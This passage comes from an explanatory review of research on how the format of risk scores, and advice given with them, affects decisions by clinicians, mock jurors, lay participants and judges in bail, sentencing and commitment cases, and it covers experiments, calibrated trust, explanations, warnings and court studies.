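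The format of a risk estimate also affected what clinicians said they would do. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up survey of 226 clinical psychologists, tested whether frequencies work by making violence easier to picture. If they do, a vivid description of the violence should also make clinicians more cautious. Psychologists who worked in forensic facilities were more likely to say they would keep a patient in hospital if they read that "20 out of 100 patients" would be violent than if they read that violence was "20% likely". Vivid descriptions had the same effect on them, but neither affected psychologists who worked elsewhere.

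Research on jurors has mostly compared numbers with labels. In *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018) simulated a hearing under laws that allow courts to confine some people with sexual offence histories after their prison sentences end. Mock jurors heard the result of the Static-99R, a tool that estimates the risk of another such offence, as either a label or a number. Jurors who heard a label chose confinement more often when the risk was higher, but jurors who heard a number did not. Jurors also distinguished poorly between the four risk levels and seemed to sort people only into "low" and "high".

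Labels were therefore more influential, but they did not make jurors more accurate. Participants generally overestimated the chance of reoffending, especially when a label indicated higher risk. In *A Two-Part Study on the Communication of Violence Risk Assessment Data*, former jurors also overestimated risk, even those who received numbers and gave the lowest ratings. Participants in *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* severely overestimated the likelihood of violence when they read only "medium risk" or a list of needed interventions. For those who received numbers, adding visual aids or examples of base rates did not change how they perceived the risk.

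Garrett and Monahan (2020) write in *Judging Risk* that the format of a risk estimate may affect whether decision-makers use it. They cite *Same Score, Different Message* (Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2014), which studied how people perceive the same Static-99R score in different formats. The study is good evidence about people who rarely see risk scores, but it may not apply to judges who see 30 a day.

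Hilton, Harris and colleagues (2005), in *Communicating Violence Risk Information to Forensic Decisionmakers*, work from the principle that good decisions place higher-risk cases under greater supervision than lower-risk ones. By this standard, a format is better if it makes decisions follow risk more closely, and more releases or more caution alone would not make it better. Krauss and colleagues' labels did better than their numbers on this measure. The frequency effect among clinicians looks less useful, because "20 out of 100" made them more cautious about a patient whose risk was the same.

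### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that the bail experiments were too small. If half of Zottola and colleagues' participants (123 people) read each format, and about half of all participants chose release with conditions, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 18 percentage points, but only about a one in three chance of detecting a difference of 10 points. The range experiment was about as sensitive, if the four estimates were evenly distributed among participants. Rodriguez acknowledges that it may have missed small effects.

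An effect of 10 percentage points would change the outcome for 1,000 of every 10,000 defendants. Kentucky's recommendations had an estimated effect of about 6 points near the line between moderate and high risk, and experiments of this size would probably not have detected an effect that small. An experiment would need about 390 participants for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

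Giving each participant several cases would also make the effect of wording easier to detect. In Virginia, a risk tool identifies some people convicted of nonviolent offences as suitable for alternatives to the usual prison or jail term. Garrett and Monahan found that individual judges gave these alternatives to between 7% and 85% of the people rated low risk. Differences this large can hide the effect of wording when each participant decides only one case. With several cases, researchers can compare the same participant's decisions under different wordings.

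But sample size is probably not the whole explanation, because the survey of 226 psychologists was smaller than either bail experiment and still found an effect. Judges may respond differently from clinicians. The best evidence for this is another study with the main title *Communicating violence risk*, which asked 403 judges about involuntary civil commitment. Each judge read one of ten versions of a case. Some versions predicted violence with a label, a probability or a frequency, while others described the person's risk or explained how to manage it.

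The three kinds of prediction led to equally strict rulings, even though judges considered labels the most useful as evidence. Predictions led to stricter rulings than the other messages, so the study was large enough to detect some effects of what judges read. Judges' legal philosophy and their fear of releasing someone who then became violent also affected how strict they were. These judges faced much the same question as the clinicians, whether to confine someone who might be violent, so the difference in results seems to have more to do with the profession than with the question. But only 18% of the judges contacted took part, and they may have been unusually interested in risk assessment.

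Training is a less convincing explanation. The clinicians in the 2000 study were specialists, and the scale influenced their estimates even when they received instruction. In the later survey, the psychologists who reacted to frequencies were those who worked in forensic facilities and presumably had the most experience with dangerous patients. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend more training in interpreting risk estimates. That may help people who invent their own meaning for "risk", but the older studies give little reason to think that it stops format from affecting people's judgments.

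The predicted outcome may matter more. If frequencies influence people through frightening images, they should have a stronger effect when the outcome is violence than when it is a missed hearing. There was little to fear in the pawn-shop case. But the difference in outcome doesn't explain why the judges in the civil commitment study, who were considering violence, also did not react to frequencies. Rodriguez and colleagues included violent offences, but compared single values with ranges and did not test frequencies.

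A format can also change how risky someone seems without changing many decisions. Suppose people react to "3 in 10" as though it meant 35%, but take "30%" at face value. Only people whose threshold for restricting a defendant lies between 30% and 35% will decide differently. If one in ten people has such a threshold, the wording changes a tenth of the decisions, even though everyone sees the defendant as riskier. This account fits the results in *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, where labels made the defendant seem much more dangerous than numbers did, but participants' decisions about sentencing and release did not differ.

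People may also decide mainly from the charge and other facts, and use the estimate to support a conclusion they have already reached. In *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors' Decisions* (Scurich and Krauss, 2013), participants who chose to confine someone thought well of a risk assessment that pointed to high risk and much less of one that pointed to low risk, although the two did not differ in substance. This explanation fits the range experiment well, since participants seldom mentioned the percentage. It fits the pawn-shop experiment less well, because the numbers did affect decisions about the white man.

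All of these experiments used written or simulated cases, which limits what they can show about real hearings but doesn't explain why their results differ. Participants did not risk criticism for releasing a defendant who then committed a crime. They also saw one estimate, whereas a judge may see the same form thousands of times and learn what a 30% risk looks like in practice, or stop reading the number. Wording could therefore matter more or less in court than in a survey.

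### What a range can express

Rodriguez tested ranges because a single figure may make a risk estimate seem more certain than it is. Whether a range shows the uncertainty more accurately depends on what the range describes.

Suppose that a court's records include 100 released defendants with a certain score, 40 of whom missed court. The best estimate of the rate for this group is 40%, but another 100 people with the same score might produce a somewhat different figure. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a rate p, based on n people, is

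p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a group of 100 people with an observed rate of 40%, the 95% confidence interval is 0.40 ± 0.096, or about 30% to 50%, the same range that Rodriguez and colleagues used. If a court calculated such intervals for many groups, about 95% of them would contain the group's true rate. With 1,000 people, the interval shrinks to 37% to 43%, and with 10,000 it is 39% to 41%. A range of 30% to 50% is therefore reasonable for a small county with 100 past cases, but it would overstate the uncertainty in a large state's estimate.

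More records do not make it easier to tell what one person will do. Even if a court knew that the rate was exactly 40%, it could not tell whether a particular defendant would be one of the 40 in 100 who miss court. The 40% figure already expresses that uncertainty, and a range would not express it better.

People with the same score can also differ in risk. In a group where 40% miss court, everyone might have a 40% chance of missing it, or half might have a 20% chance and half a 60% chance. Court records look the same in both cases because they show only whether each person missed court. To tell the cases apart, researchers need another fact about each person, such as whether they work night shifts. A confidence interval does not measure this variation, so a judge who reads "30% to 50%" as the range of risk among individual defendants is misreading it.

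The interval also leaves out the effect of judges' earlier decisions. Suppose the 100 people in the records came from a group of 150, and judges jailed the other 50. The rate for the whole group would be 27% (40 out of 150) if none of those 50 would have missed court if released, and 60% (90 out of 150) if all of them would have. These limits are extreme, but they show that the real uncertainty can be larger than the interval. Using a rate from another county or from several years ago adds more uncertainty.

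Under the cut-off rule from the previous section, a range should lead to the same decision as its midpoint if the midpoint is the best estimate. Suppose the group's true rate is equally likely to be 30% or 50%. The expected loss from release is then the average of 0.3 × C_FN and 0.5 × C_FN, which is 0.4 × C_FN, the same as if the rate were certainly 40%. A judge who treats the range as 50% to be safe is counting caution twice, because the cut-off already reflects how much worse a mistaken release is than a mistaken detention. Participants who made the same decision after reading "40%" and "30% to 50%" may have used the range correctly or ignored it, and the experiment can't show which.

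A range is more useful when a judge has other information about the group. A judge who has seen many defendants with this score return to court has more reason to doubt a 40% estimate based on 100 cases than one based on 10,000. A range can also show when two risk levels are hard to tell apart. If the range is 30% to 50% at one level and 35% to 55% at the next, the records give only weak evidence that the second group is riskier, and a judge should hesitate to treat its members more harshly. A form could show the basis of the estimate by stating, "Of 100 people with this score whom judges released, 40 missed a court date."

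## Trust in the score, and whether explanations and warnings improve it

A judge who understands what a 40% risk means still has to decide how much to rely on it. The defendant may have a new job that the score doesn't reflect, or the judge may be reading too much into how the defendant stood in court. Researchers have tried to help people make this choice by explaining the score, telling them how past cases turned out, asking for their own prediction first, and warning them about the tool's limits. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2021, and the participants were lay people, not judges.

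### Agreement, reliance and calibrated trust

A judge agrees with a recommendation when the decision matches it, and relies on it to the extent that it changed the decision. A judge who reads a recommendation to release a defendant, and would have released them anyway, has agreed without relying on it. Court records show only agreement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendations about 70% of the time in the Dane County trial, but that figure alone cannot show how many decisions the PSA changed. Judges can also cite a score to defend a decision they would have made without it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, reports that judges at pretrial hearings invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions.

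Calibrated trust means following advice when it is likely to be right and departing from it when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a judge and a tool each predict whether 100 released defendants will attend court, and they agree on 70 and disagree on 30. Each defendant either attends or doesn't, so either the judge or the tool is right in each disagreement. Suppose the tool is right in 18 of them and the judge in 12.

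| What the judge does in the 30 disagreements | Follows the tool when it is right | Follows the tool when it is wrong | Correct decisions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Follows half at random (on average) | 9 | 6 | 15 | 3 |
| Always follows | 18 | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Follows half, mostly when the tool is right | 12 | 3 | 21 | 9 |
| Follows only when the tool is right | 18 | 0 | 30 | 18 |

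The gain is the number of times the judge follows good advice minus the number of times they follow bad advice. A judge who follows the advice half the time, but chooses fairly well when to follow it, gains 9 correct decisions, compared with 6 for a judge who always follows it. A court that measured success by compliance would wrongly rank the second judge higher. A measure that makes judges comply more often may therefore do nothing to help them tell good advice from bad, and vice versa.

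No judge could gain all 18, because whether a person comes to court depends partly on chance, such as a bus breaking down or a child falling ill. The table also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, which many judges would not accept.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice too readily, for instance by ignoring something said at the hearing that contradicts it, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it too readily. How often a person follows the advice isn't enough to identify either tendency, because "too readily" depends on how good the advice is and what else the person knows. The same judge can also make both mistakes. For example, a judge who follows the tool at random might accept 6 pieces of bad advice and reject 9 pieces of good advice.

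Research on lay people does not clearly show whether they trust algorithms more or less than they trust people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found in six experiments that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people saw algorithmic assessments as less fair and trustworthy than identical human ones. The two results are compatible, since someone can think a score unfair and still move an estimate towards it. The tasks also differed. Logg and colleagues used tasks such as making forecasts and estimates about a picture, which do not involve deciding whether to detain someone.

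### How much advice changes people's predictions

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, measured reliance directly by asking people to predict twice. They recruited 103 Americans online from a pool of people who had reported serving on a jury, although only 74% said so again in the survey. Participants read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, giving each person's age, sex, charge and criminal record. For each defendant, they predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years, then saw a tool's yes-or-no prediction and predicted again. Participants saw a note that the tool was right for 68% of defendants.

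Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%, after seeing the tool's predictions. Their rate of agreement with the tool rose from 71.7% to 77.3%. Because most of this agreement existed beforehand, the final figure alone could make participants seem more reliant on the tool than they were.

Participants' accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, which was still below the tool's. The published totals allow a rough check of whether participants knew when to follow the tool. If the tool was right about 68% of these cases, it made about 400 more correct predictions than the participants did at first. All of that difference must come from the 1,458 cases in which they disagreed, so the tool was right in about 930 of these (64%) and the participants in about 530. The tool's share is close to the 18 in 30 in the invented example.

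Participants switched to the tool's prediction 340 times and switched away from it 50 times after agreeing at first. If they had picked these cases at random, they would have gained about 74 correct predictions on average, but they gained about 72. They improved because the tool predicted better than they did, and there is no sign that they could tell which cases to switch on.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants' final predictions differed from the tool's more often when the defendant's COMPAS score was near the middle of its scale, where prediction is harder. But participants had reached most of these predictions before seeing any advice, so the finding does not show that they were selective about when to change their predictions in response to it.

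The study also concludes that advice had more effect when it predicted no new crime. Participants moved toward predicting no new crime 260 times and toward predicting one 130 times. Much of this gap arose because they had more opportunities to move in the first direction. They had initially predicted a new crime when the tool predicted none 1,149 times, and the reverse only 309 times. Advice reduced the first group of disagreements by 18% and the second by 26%, so among people who disagreed with the tool, its advice was no less persuasive when it predicted a crime.

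In two further studies, the researchers tried to get people to use the advice more. Groups of 20 participants learned after every case whether the defendant had committed a new crime, but they did not follow the tool more than before, even when the researchers arranged the early cases so that the tool was mostly right. Paying people for correct predictions also had no effect on how often they changed their minds.

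Paying participants to match the tool raised the share of predictions they changed from about 8% to between 14% and 16%. Accuracy reached 64.5% in the version with the heaviest penalty for departing from the tool and being wrong. This matches the gain in the table for a judge who follows the tool more often without choosing better when to follow it, although 20 people are too few to be sure of the gain's size. Requiring judges to give a reason for each override, as Kentucky did, arguably creates a mild incentive of the same kind.

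### Six ways of presenting the same prediction

Another 2019 experiment, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, varied how people received the tool's estimate. Its lay participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the pretrial part, 1,156 participants each assessed 40 defendants, drawn from 300 real people whom courts had released. They estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, the chance that each defendant would miss court or be rearrested before trial. Green and Chen built the tool themselves, and its accuracy (an AUC of 0.66) was similar to that of the tools courts use.

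Participants earned more money for better estimates. The score for each estimate was

1 − (estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a person who failed and 0 for a person who did not. An estimate of 30% scores 0.91 if the person complies and 0.51 if the person fails. The tool's own average was 0.803.

| Condition | What participants saw | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | The description only | 191 | 0.750 |
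| Prediction | The description and the tool's estimate | 200 | 0.774 |
| Pre-filled answer | The same, with the tool's estimate already selected on the form | 195 | Not significantly different from "prediction" |
| Own prediction first | The description, then the tool's estimate and a chance to revise | 186 | 0.782 |
| Explanation | The tool's estimate and the facts that raised or lowered it most | 174 | Not significantly different from "prediction" |
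| Feedback | The tool's estimate, then the real outcome after each answer | 210 | 0.751 |

Seeing the tool's estimate helped participants, but no group did as well as the tool alone. Even the best group did no better than a person would have done by answering "30%" every time. About 32% of the 300 defendants failed, so that strategy would have scored about 0.78. Participants who didn't know the failure rate could not have used it, but the comparison suggests that much of the benefit of advice may come from learning roughly how common failure is.

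The group that predicted first provides some support for this. Their initial estimates, made before they saw the tool's estimate for that defendant, scored an average of 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw the tool. About two-thirds of their advantage therefore came from what they had learned from earlier cases. Predicting first improved the final score by only 0.008 over just seeing the tool's estimate, which was barely statistically significant. A second part of the experiment, in which 732 people judged loan applicants, had a similar result, so chance is a less likely explanation.

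Feedback made participants' predictions worse. On the first defendant, 43% of participants in this group gave the same estimate as the tool, but on later defendants the rate averaged 26%. They also began to answer 0% or 100% much more often, probably because feedback about one person can only show that the predicted event happened or that it didn't. Someone who answers 30% and learns that the defendant was rearrested may feel that the estimate was wrong, even though three in ten people at that risk are expected to be rearrested. If the true risk is 30%, answering 0% scores 0.70 on average, which is worse than the 0.79 for answering 30%.

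Judges get more misleading feedback, since they can find out about mistaken releases but not mistaken detentions. Immediate and complete feedback did not help in either of these experiments, so judges are unlikely to learn when to trust a score from occasional news of failures. Summaries of many cases might work better because they show rates instead of single outcomes, but neither experiment tested them.

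Green and Chen also measured how far each estimate moved towards the tool's. If b is the average estimate that people without advice gave for a defendant, r is the tool's estimate and p is a participant's estimate, the tool's influence is

(p − b) / (r − b).

If people without advice estimate 50%, the tool predicts 30% and a participant estimates 40%, the tool's influence is 0.5. If participants' trust were calibrated, the tool would influence them more for defendants about whom it is more accurate. This did not happen in any condition in the pretrial part. In three of the five groups that saw the tool, including the group that received explanations, participants relied on it less when it was more accurate. Their confidence in their estimates also did not indicate how accurate those estimates were.

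This test is hard to pass because the tool's "accuracy" for one defendant depends on how the case turned out. A well-founded estimate of 20% scores badly for the one person in five who fails, and nobody could have known beforehand who that would be. Such luck can explain why influence and accuracy were unrelated in some groups, but it does not as easily explain why they were negatively related in others.

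### What an explanation can tell a judge

There are several ways to explain a score. One is to list how much each fact contributed. Another is to show similar past cases and their outcomes. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have produced a different result. The 21-year-old from the earlier example has 7 points for new criminal activity (NCA), which puts him at level 5, and his score could come with any of these explanations:

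- **Contributions.** The pending charge added 3 points, his age 2, and the misdemeanor conviction and the missed hearing 1 each.
- **Similar cases.** The court could report how many released defendants at the same level police arrested again before trial.
- **Counterfactual.** If he were 23, he would have 5 points and be at level 4.

The first and third of these require no special software for the PSA, because its published points already show the arithmetic. A pending charge adds the same 3 points for every defendant. The tool in Green and Chen's experiment combined many small decision trees. In such a model, the effect of one fact can depend on all the others, so researchers have to run a separate calculation to estimate each fact's contribution.

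An explanation can help a judge spot a mistake in the data, such as a pending charge that another court has dismissed. It can also prevent double counting, which happens when a judge raises the tool's estimate because of a missed hearing that the estimate already includes. Green and Chen hoped that their explanations would prevent this, but participants who received them did no better than those who saw only the estimate. Green and Chen also cite earlier studies in which varying the explanation did not affect people's accuracy, and in which people performed no better with simple models than with opaque ones.

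In the loans part of Green and Chen's experiment, explanations seemed to help people judge when to rely on the tool, since participants who saw them relied on it more when it was more accurate. None of the other nine combinations of presentation and setting tested for this had that result. In the pretrial part, participants shown the same kind of explanation relied on the tool more when it was less accurate.

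Explanations of this sort probably help little, because they describe how the tool reached its result, and that description is the same whether the result turns out to be right or wrong. If two men have identical records and only one returns to court, both still have the same points for the same reasons. The explanation can help a judge tell them apart only if the judge knows something that the points leave out and recognises that it matters. For example, a judge who sees that the score does not include employment might reasonably give weight to a new job.

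Participants in these experiments had almost no information beyond the facts that the tool used, although those in Green and Chen's study also saw the defendant's race and sex. The records were accurate, so nobody could benefit from spotting a false entry. The results are therefore good evidence that explanations do not help people reinterpret facts the tool has already counted. They are weak evidence about whether explanations help when a record is wrong, for example when a defence lawyer notices that a conviction belongs to someone else.

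The explanations were also short lists. A language model can now write a paragraph about each defendant, and people may react differently to fluent prose than to a list. Such a paragraph could be persuasive without accurately describing how the score was produced. For the PSA, an accurate paragraph could do little more than restate the points in words, so a court should have a specific reason for adding one.

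### How a score can change the weight given to risk

A judge who accepts a prediction must still weigh it against the harm of jail. Supporters of risk tools generally assume that a score improves the prediction without changing how judges do this weighing. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this assumption with 2,140 lay participants, of whom 1,040 worked on pretrial cases and the rest on government home-improvement loans.

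A score could change people's estimates of risk, their cut-offs (as a recommendation does in McLaughlin and Spiess's model), or both, and comparing decisions made with and without a score would not have shown which. To separate these effects, the researchers asked some participants to estimate risk and others to decide whether to release or detain. No one did both, because being asked about risk would itself have drawn attention to it. Half the people in each group saw the tool's estimates. The researchers then used the participants' average risk estimate for each defendant to stand for what the people making decisions believed.

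In the pretrial cases, participants who saw the tool made more accurate estimates and detained slightly fewer people (42.1%, compared with 44.5% without it). Their decisions also depended more strongly on perceived risk. Each increase of 10 percentage points in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 2.39 with the tool, compared with 1.82 without it. With the tool, a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% was 6.3 percentage points less likely to be detained, while one with a perceived risk of 60% was 8.7 points more likely.

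The equations Green and Chen fitted imply that participants were evenly split between release and detention at a perceived risk of about 46% without the tool and 45% with it. The typical cut-off therefore hardly moved, but participants divided more sharply on either side of it with the tool. Under the cost rule described earlier, a judge would release everyone below one fixed cut-off and detain everyone above it, so the sharper division could count as greater consistency.

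Green and Chen object that when a decision depends more on risk, it depends less on everything else, including the harm that jail does to a particular person and their family. They regard this as a change in public policy that no legislature has approved, and they also found that it widened the racial gap in detention. Paying more attention to risk was an improvement if participants had previously been responding to irrelevant details, but a loss if they had been sparing the people whom jail would hurt most.

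In the loan decisions, the tool gave participants better information and lowered the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, which should have led to many more approvals. But participants rejected about as many applicants as before, 23.1% compared with 22.1%, because the tool also made them more cautious. It roughly doubled the odds of rejection at any given level of perceived risk.

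One weakness is that the researchers had to infer what participants believed about risk. Without the tool, participants' estimates for the same defendant probably varied more, so their decisions would follow the average estimate less closely even if everyone gave risk the same weight. The sharper division in the pretrial cases could therefore come partly from the tool bringing estimates closer together. Green and Chen report that their data rule out a related explanation, that participants merely became more confident in their estimates. The objection about varying estimates is weaker for the loans, where rejections rose at nearly every level of perceived risk.

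Participants who saw the tool gave risk more weight in their decisions than those who did not, but they did not seem to notice the change. They expressed less support than the others for basing decisions on risk. Asking judges whether a score influences them may therefore not produce reliable answers.

### Warnings about the tool's limits

Some courts have tried to prevent too much reliance on risk scores with a warning. The Wisconsin Supreme Court has required one for scores used at sentencing since *State v. Loomis* (2016). *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested whether such warnings work. The study recruited 878 lay Americans with jury experience and used 50 past cases with known outcomes, according to Max Planck Law's summary of the same title.

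The court's warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, and how confident participants felt, but not whether they granted bail. The warnings also did not make participants better at identifying the people who reoffended within two years. The wording of a risk estimate can likewise change how risky someone seems without changing the decision.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača then looked for conditions that would make a warning matter more. Plainer language made essentially no difference, nor did telling people how inaccurate the predictions were. Bail decisions also stayed the same when participants saw the prediction straight away instead of first deciding without it, and when the researchers included more violent cases.

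Only a much stronger intervention, which combined feedback, payment for being right and strong graphical warnings, clearly reduced how often participants followed the advice. But the reduction was larger where the advice was closer to the truth.

The earlier example shows why this is a bad outcome. Suppose a judge follows the tool in 20 of the 30 disagreements, 12 times when it is right and 8 times when it is wrong, for a net gain of 4 correct decisions. A warning then leads the judge to follow it 8 fewer times. If the tool was wrong in all 8 of those cases, the gain rises to 12. If it was right in all 8, the judge makes 4 fewer correct decisions than without the tool. The rate of following falls by the same amount either way, so a court that looked only at that rate might conclude in both cases that the warning had made judges appropriately sceptical.

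A warning worded the same way for every defendant can make people more or less willing to follow the tool in general, but it gives them no reason to distrust one prediction more than another. A specific warning could. In rural South Dakota, for example, one common tool failed to predict missed hearings among Native American defendants. If a note appeared only for those defendants, judges would know when to give the score less weight.

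*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) develops another approach, in which the tool gives advice only when the advice is likely to help. This resembles McLaughlin and Spiess's proposal to withhold some recommendations, and it does not depend on people recognising bad advice. However, the designer must know in which cases people decide well on their own, which is hard to learn from court records.

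### From lay participants to judges

Experiments with lay people can show how people tend to respond to a risk score, but judges differ from the participants in experience, responsibility and the information they have. Green and Chen argue that the results may still apply, because research has found that judges share many of the biases of lay people. They also cite evidence that experts use algorithmic forecasts less effectively than lay people do, which would make it harder for judges to trust a score only as much as its accuracy warrants. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues deliberately chose lay people because judges come from courts with different customs and some already use a risk tool every day, which would make it harder to isolate the effect of algorithmic advice.

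Green and Chen summarise an experiment with 340 judges in a simulated sentencing. A risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. The study did not measure how risky the judges thought each defendant was, so it cannot show whether the assessment changed their predictions or the weight they gave to risk.

In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite the two 2019 experiments as the laboratory evidence on how advice affects predictions of reoffending, and they describe research on decision aids in courts as still at an early stage. They see no sign in the available evidence that judges rely too much on scores. In Virginia, the effect of a sentencing tool's recommendations shrank over time, whereas growing automation bias would have increased it.

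That is reassuring about how often judges follow the advice, but less reassuring about whether they follow it in the right cases. A judge who departs from many recommendations can still follow the wrong ones, like the invented judge who follows them at random. Judges could also do better than the people in these experiments, who mostly had no facts that the tool lacked. At a hearing, a judge may learn that the defendant has started treatment, has nowhere to sleep or missed the last court date because of a hospital stay. Only decisions in real cases can show whether judges use such facts to correct the score or give them more weight than they deserve.

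## What judges do with risk scores in court

Studies of real courts usually compare judges' decisions before and after the court adopted a risk tool. It is hard to separate the tool's effect from the effects of everything else that changed at the time. In Kentucky, Texas and Virginia, scores or recommendations seem to have changed decisions at first, but the effect later shrank or disappeared. Interviews with judges suggest several reasons why they depart from the advice.

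### Early effects that faded

In 2018 the law professor Megan Stevenson published a study of bail decisions in Kentucky before and after the 2011 law that introduced release recommendations. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, and by more among people labeled low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

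The release rate rose by much less than those 13 points, probably because many defendants who no longer had to pay bail would have found the money and been released anyway.

The study's main weakness is that other things changed in Kentucky during the period. The law also replaced arrests with citations for some minor offences, which left judges with a more serious mix of defendants and could make the early rise look smaller than it was. In 2013 the state replaced its own tool with the PSA, so part of the later decline could have come from different scores. Albright's comparison of defendants just above and below a risk cutoff is less affected by these problems and supports the view that the recommendations changed decisions.

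*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) gives clearer evidence because it examines a large Texas county that introduced risk scores overnight. Non-financial bonds, which release a defendant without payment, became 6.5% more common, and pretrial detention became 8.5% less common. These are relative changes, so if 60 in 100 defendants would have received a non-financial bond without the scores, about 64 would have received one with them. Neither effect lasted longer than two months.

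Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018) describe in a working paper how Travis County, which includes Austin, began using Ohio's pretrial tool on 14 January 2013 without announcing the date. The tool counts employment, housing stability and drug abuse as well as age and criminal record. The county had no research-based score before that day, and about 76% of defendants received one afterwards. Pretrial officers often added a recommendation to release or detain.

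The researchers used a regression discontinuity, which looks for a jump in the outcome on the day of the switch. In its simplest form, the equation is

outcome = a + b × after + c × days + d × (after × days) + error.

Here "after" is 1 for people booked into jail on or after 14 January and 0 for everyone else, and "days" counts from that date. The equation fits one straight trend before the switch and another after it, and b is the gap between them on that day. Comparing averages before and after the switch would count an existing trend as part of the scores' effect. If non-financial bonds were already becoming more common by one percentage point a month, the average for the year after the switch would be 12 points higher than for the year before even if the scores had no effect, but b would be zero.

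The method would fail if different kinds of people entered the jail just before and just after the switch. Sloan and colleagues found no jump in the number of bookings. They also ran 21 tests for jumps in defendants' characteristics, such as age, criminal history and poverty, and found only two statistically significant jumps, both very small.

The estimates average over everyone booked, including people who never received a score. If the policy affected only people who received one, and the two groups were otherwise alike, its effect on them was about a third larger than the estimates. The main weakness is that the method measures only what happened around one date in one county. It also can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the recommendation that often came with it. Records of the type of bond were missing for about 11% of defendants, although county staff believed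 this was unrelated to the new policy.

The evidence about misconduct is less clear. The working paper ruled out a meaningful increase in violent rearrests, but found weak signs of a small increase in nonviolent ones. Sloan and colleagues add that Stevenson's study of Kentucky linked the use of risk scores to more missed hearings and more pretrial crime. Both should rise somewhat when a court releases more people, because some of those it would otherwise have jailed will miss hearings or commit crimes.

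*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examined sentencing in Virginia, which offers a comparison with bail. It found that risk scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones. A study that measured only the average sentence could miss both changes, because they partly cancel out. The scores' effect on sentences weakened over time.

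Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation from the same research in which judges always followed the tool's advice to divert people from prison. Sentences became shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending rose slightly. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, which may be wrong if judges had good reasons for imprisoning them. Sentencing also differs from bail because a judge may impose a long sentence as punishment, even on someone unlikely to reoffend. The Virginia results show that judges can respond to a score, but they are weak evidence of how many more people a bail court would release.

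### Separating the tool from other reforms

When a court system adopts a risk tool alongside other reforms, a study can easily credit the tool with the effects of those reforms. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, replaced another risk tool with the PSA in 2014 and changed related policies at the same time. According to *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, by the research organisation MDRC, the county then used less money bail and held fewer defendants in jail than it would have without the changes. Fewer cases ended in guilty pleas and convictions, possibly because defendants who were already free had less reason to plead guilty to get out. MDRC found no evidence that more defendants missed court or faced new charges.

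But most of the change in release conditions happened at a step before staff had completed the PSA report, so MDRC concludes that the information in the report had at most a small effect on the conditions judges set. The results are good evidence that the county could jail fewer people without a detectable rise in misconduct, but not that scores made judges more lenient. The county also already had a risk tool, so the study cannot show what happens when judges receive a score for the first time.

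The same problem affects meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies. Viljoen and colleagues published one in 2019 covering 22 observational studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that risk tools were associated with an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for recidivism. If a court jails 40% of people without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 would mean jailing about 30% with one. If 30% of people would otherwise reoffend, an odds ratio of 0.85 would mean that about 27% do.

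Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but a fall in the share of people jailed from 40% to 30% would matter a great deal to courts and defendants. A better reason for caution is that Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Officials who adopt a risk tool have often already decided to jail fewer people, and may change charging rules, supervision or bail policy in the same year. A simple before-and-after study of Mecklenburg County would have attributed the effects of all its reforms to the PSA. Averaging many such studies gives a more precise figure but does not remove the bias.

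### How judges describe using a score

*The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with judges in three cities that were among the first to use the PSA. The title refers to a theory from earlier experiments with trial judges: judges first reach a quick, intuitive decision, which slower reasoning can then correct. "Override" here means correcting a hunch rather than departing from a recommendation, as it does elsewhere. DeMichele and colleagues suggest that a risk score can prompt the correction, but they use the theory to interpret their interviews and do not test it.

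One judge described the kind of conflict the theory covers. The judge found it hard to accept releasing someone charged with a serious burglary, even though data from a million cases indicated that the person was unlikely to commit another. A judge who stops to ask whether such a hunch is right may decide differently.

Other judges seemed to decide first and then check the score against their decision. Those who liked the PSA most tended to see it as confirming their own conclusions and as useful for younger and less experienced colleagues. One praised the tool but saw no need to rely on it himself. He would depart from its recommendation if a defendant had known mental health problems or faced a weapons charge. A score used this way corrects few hunches, because judges look for a reason to reject it when it conflicts with their decision.

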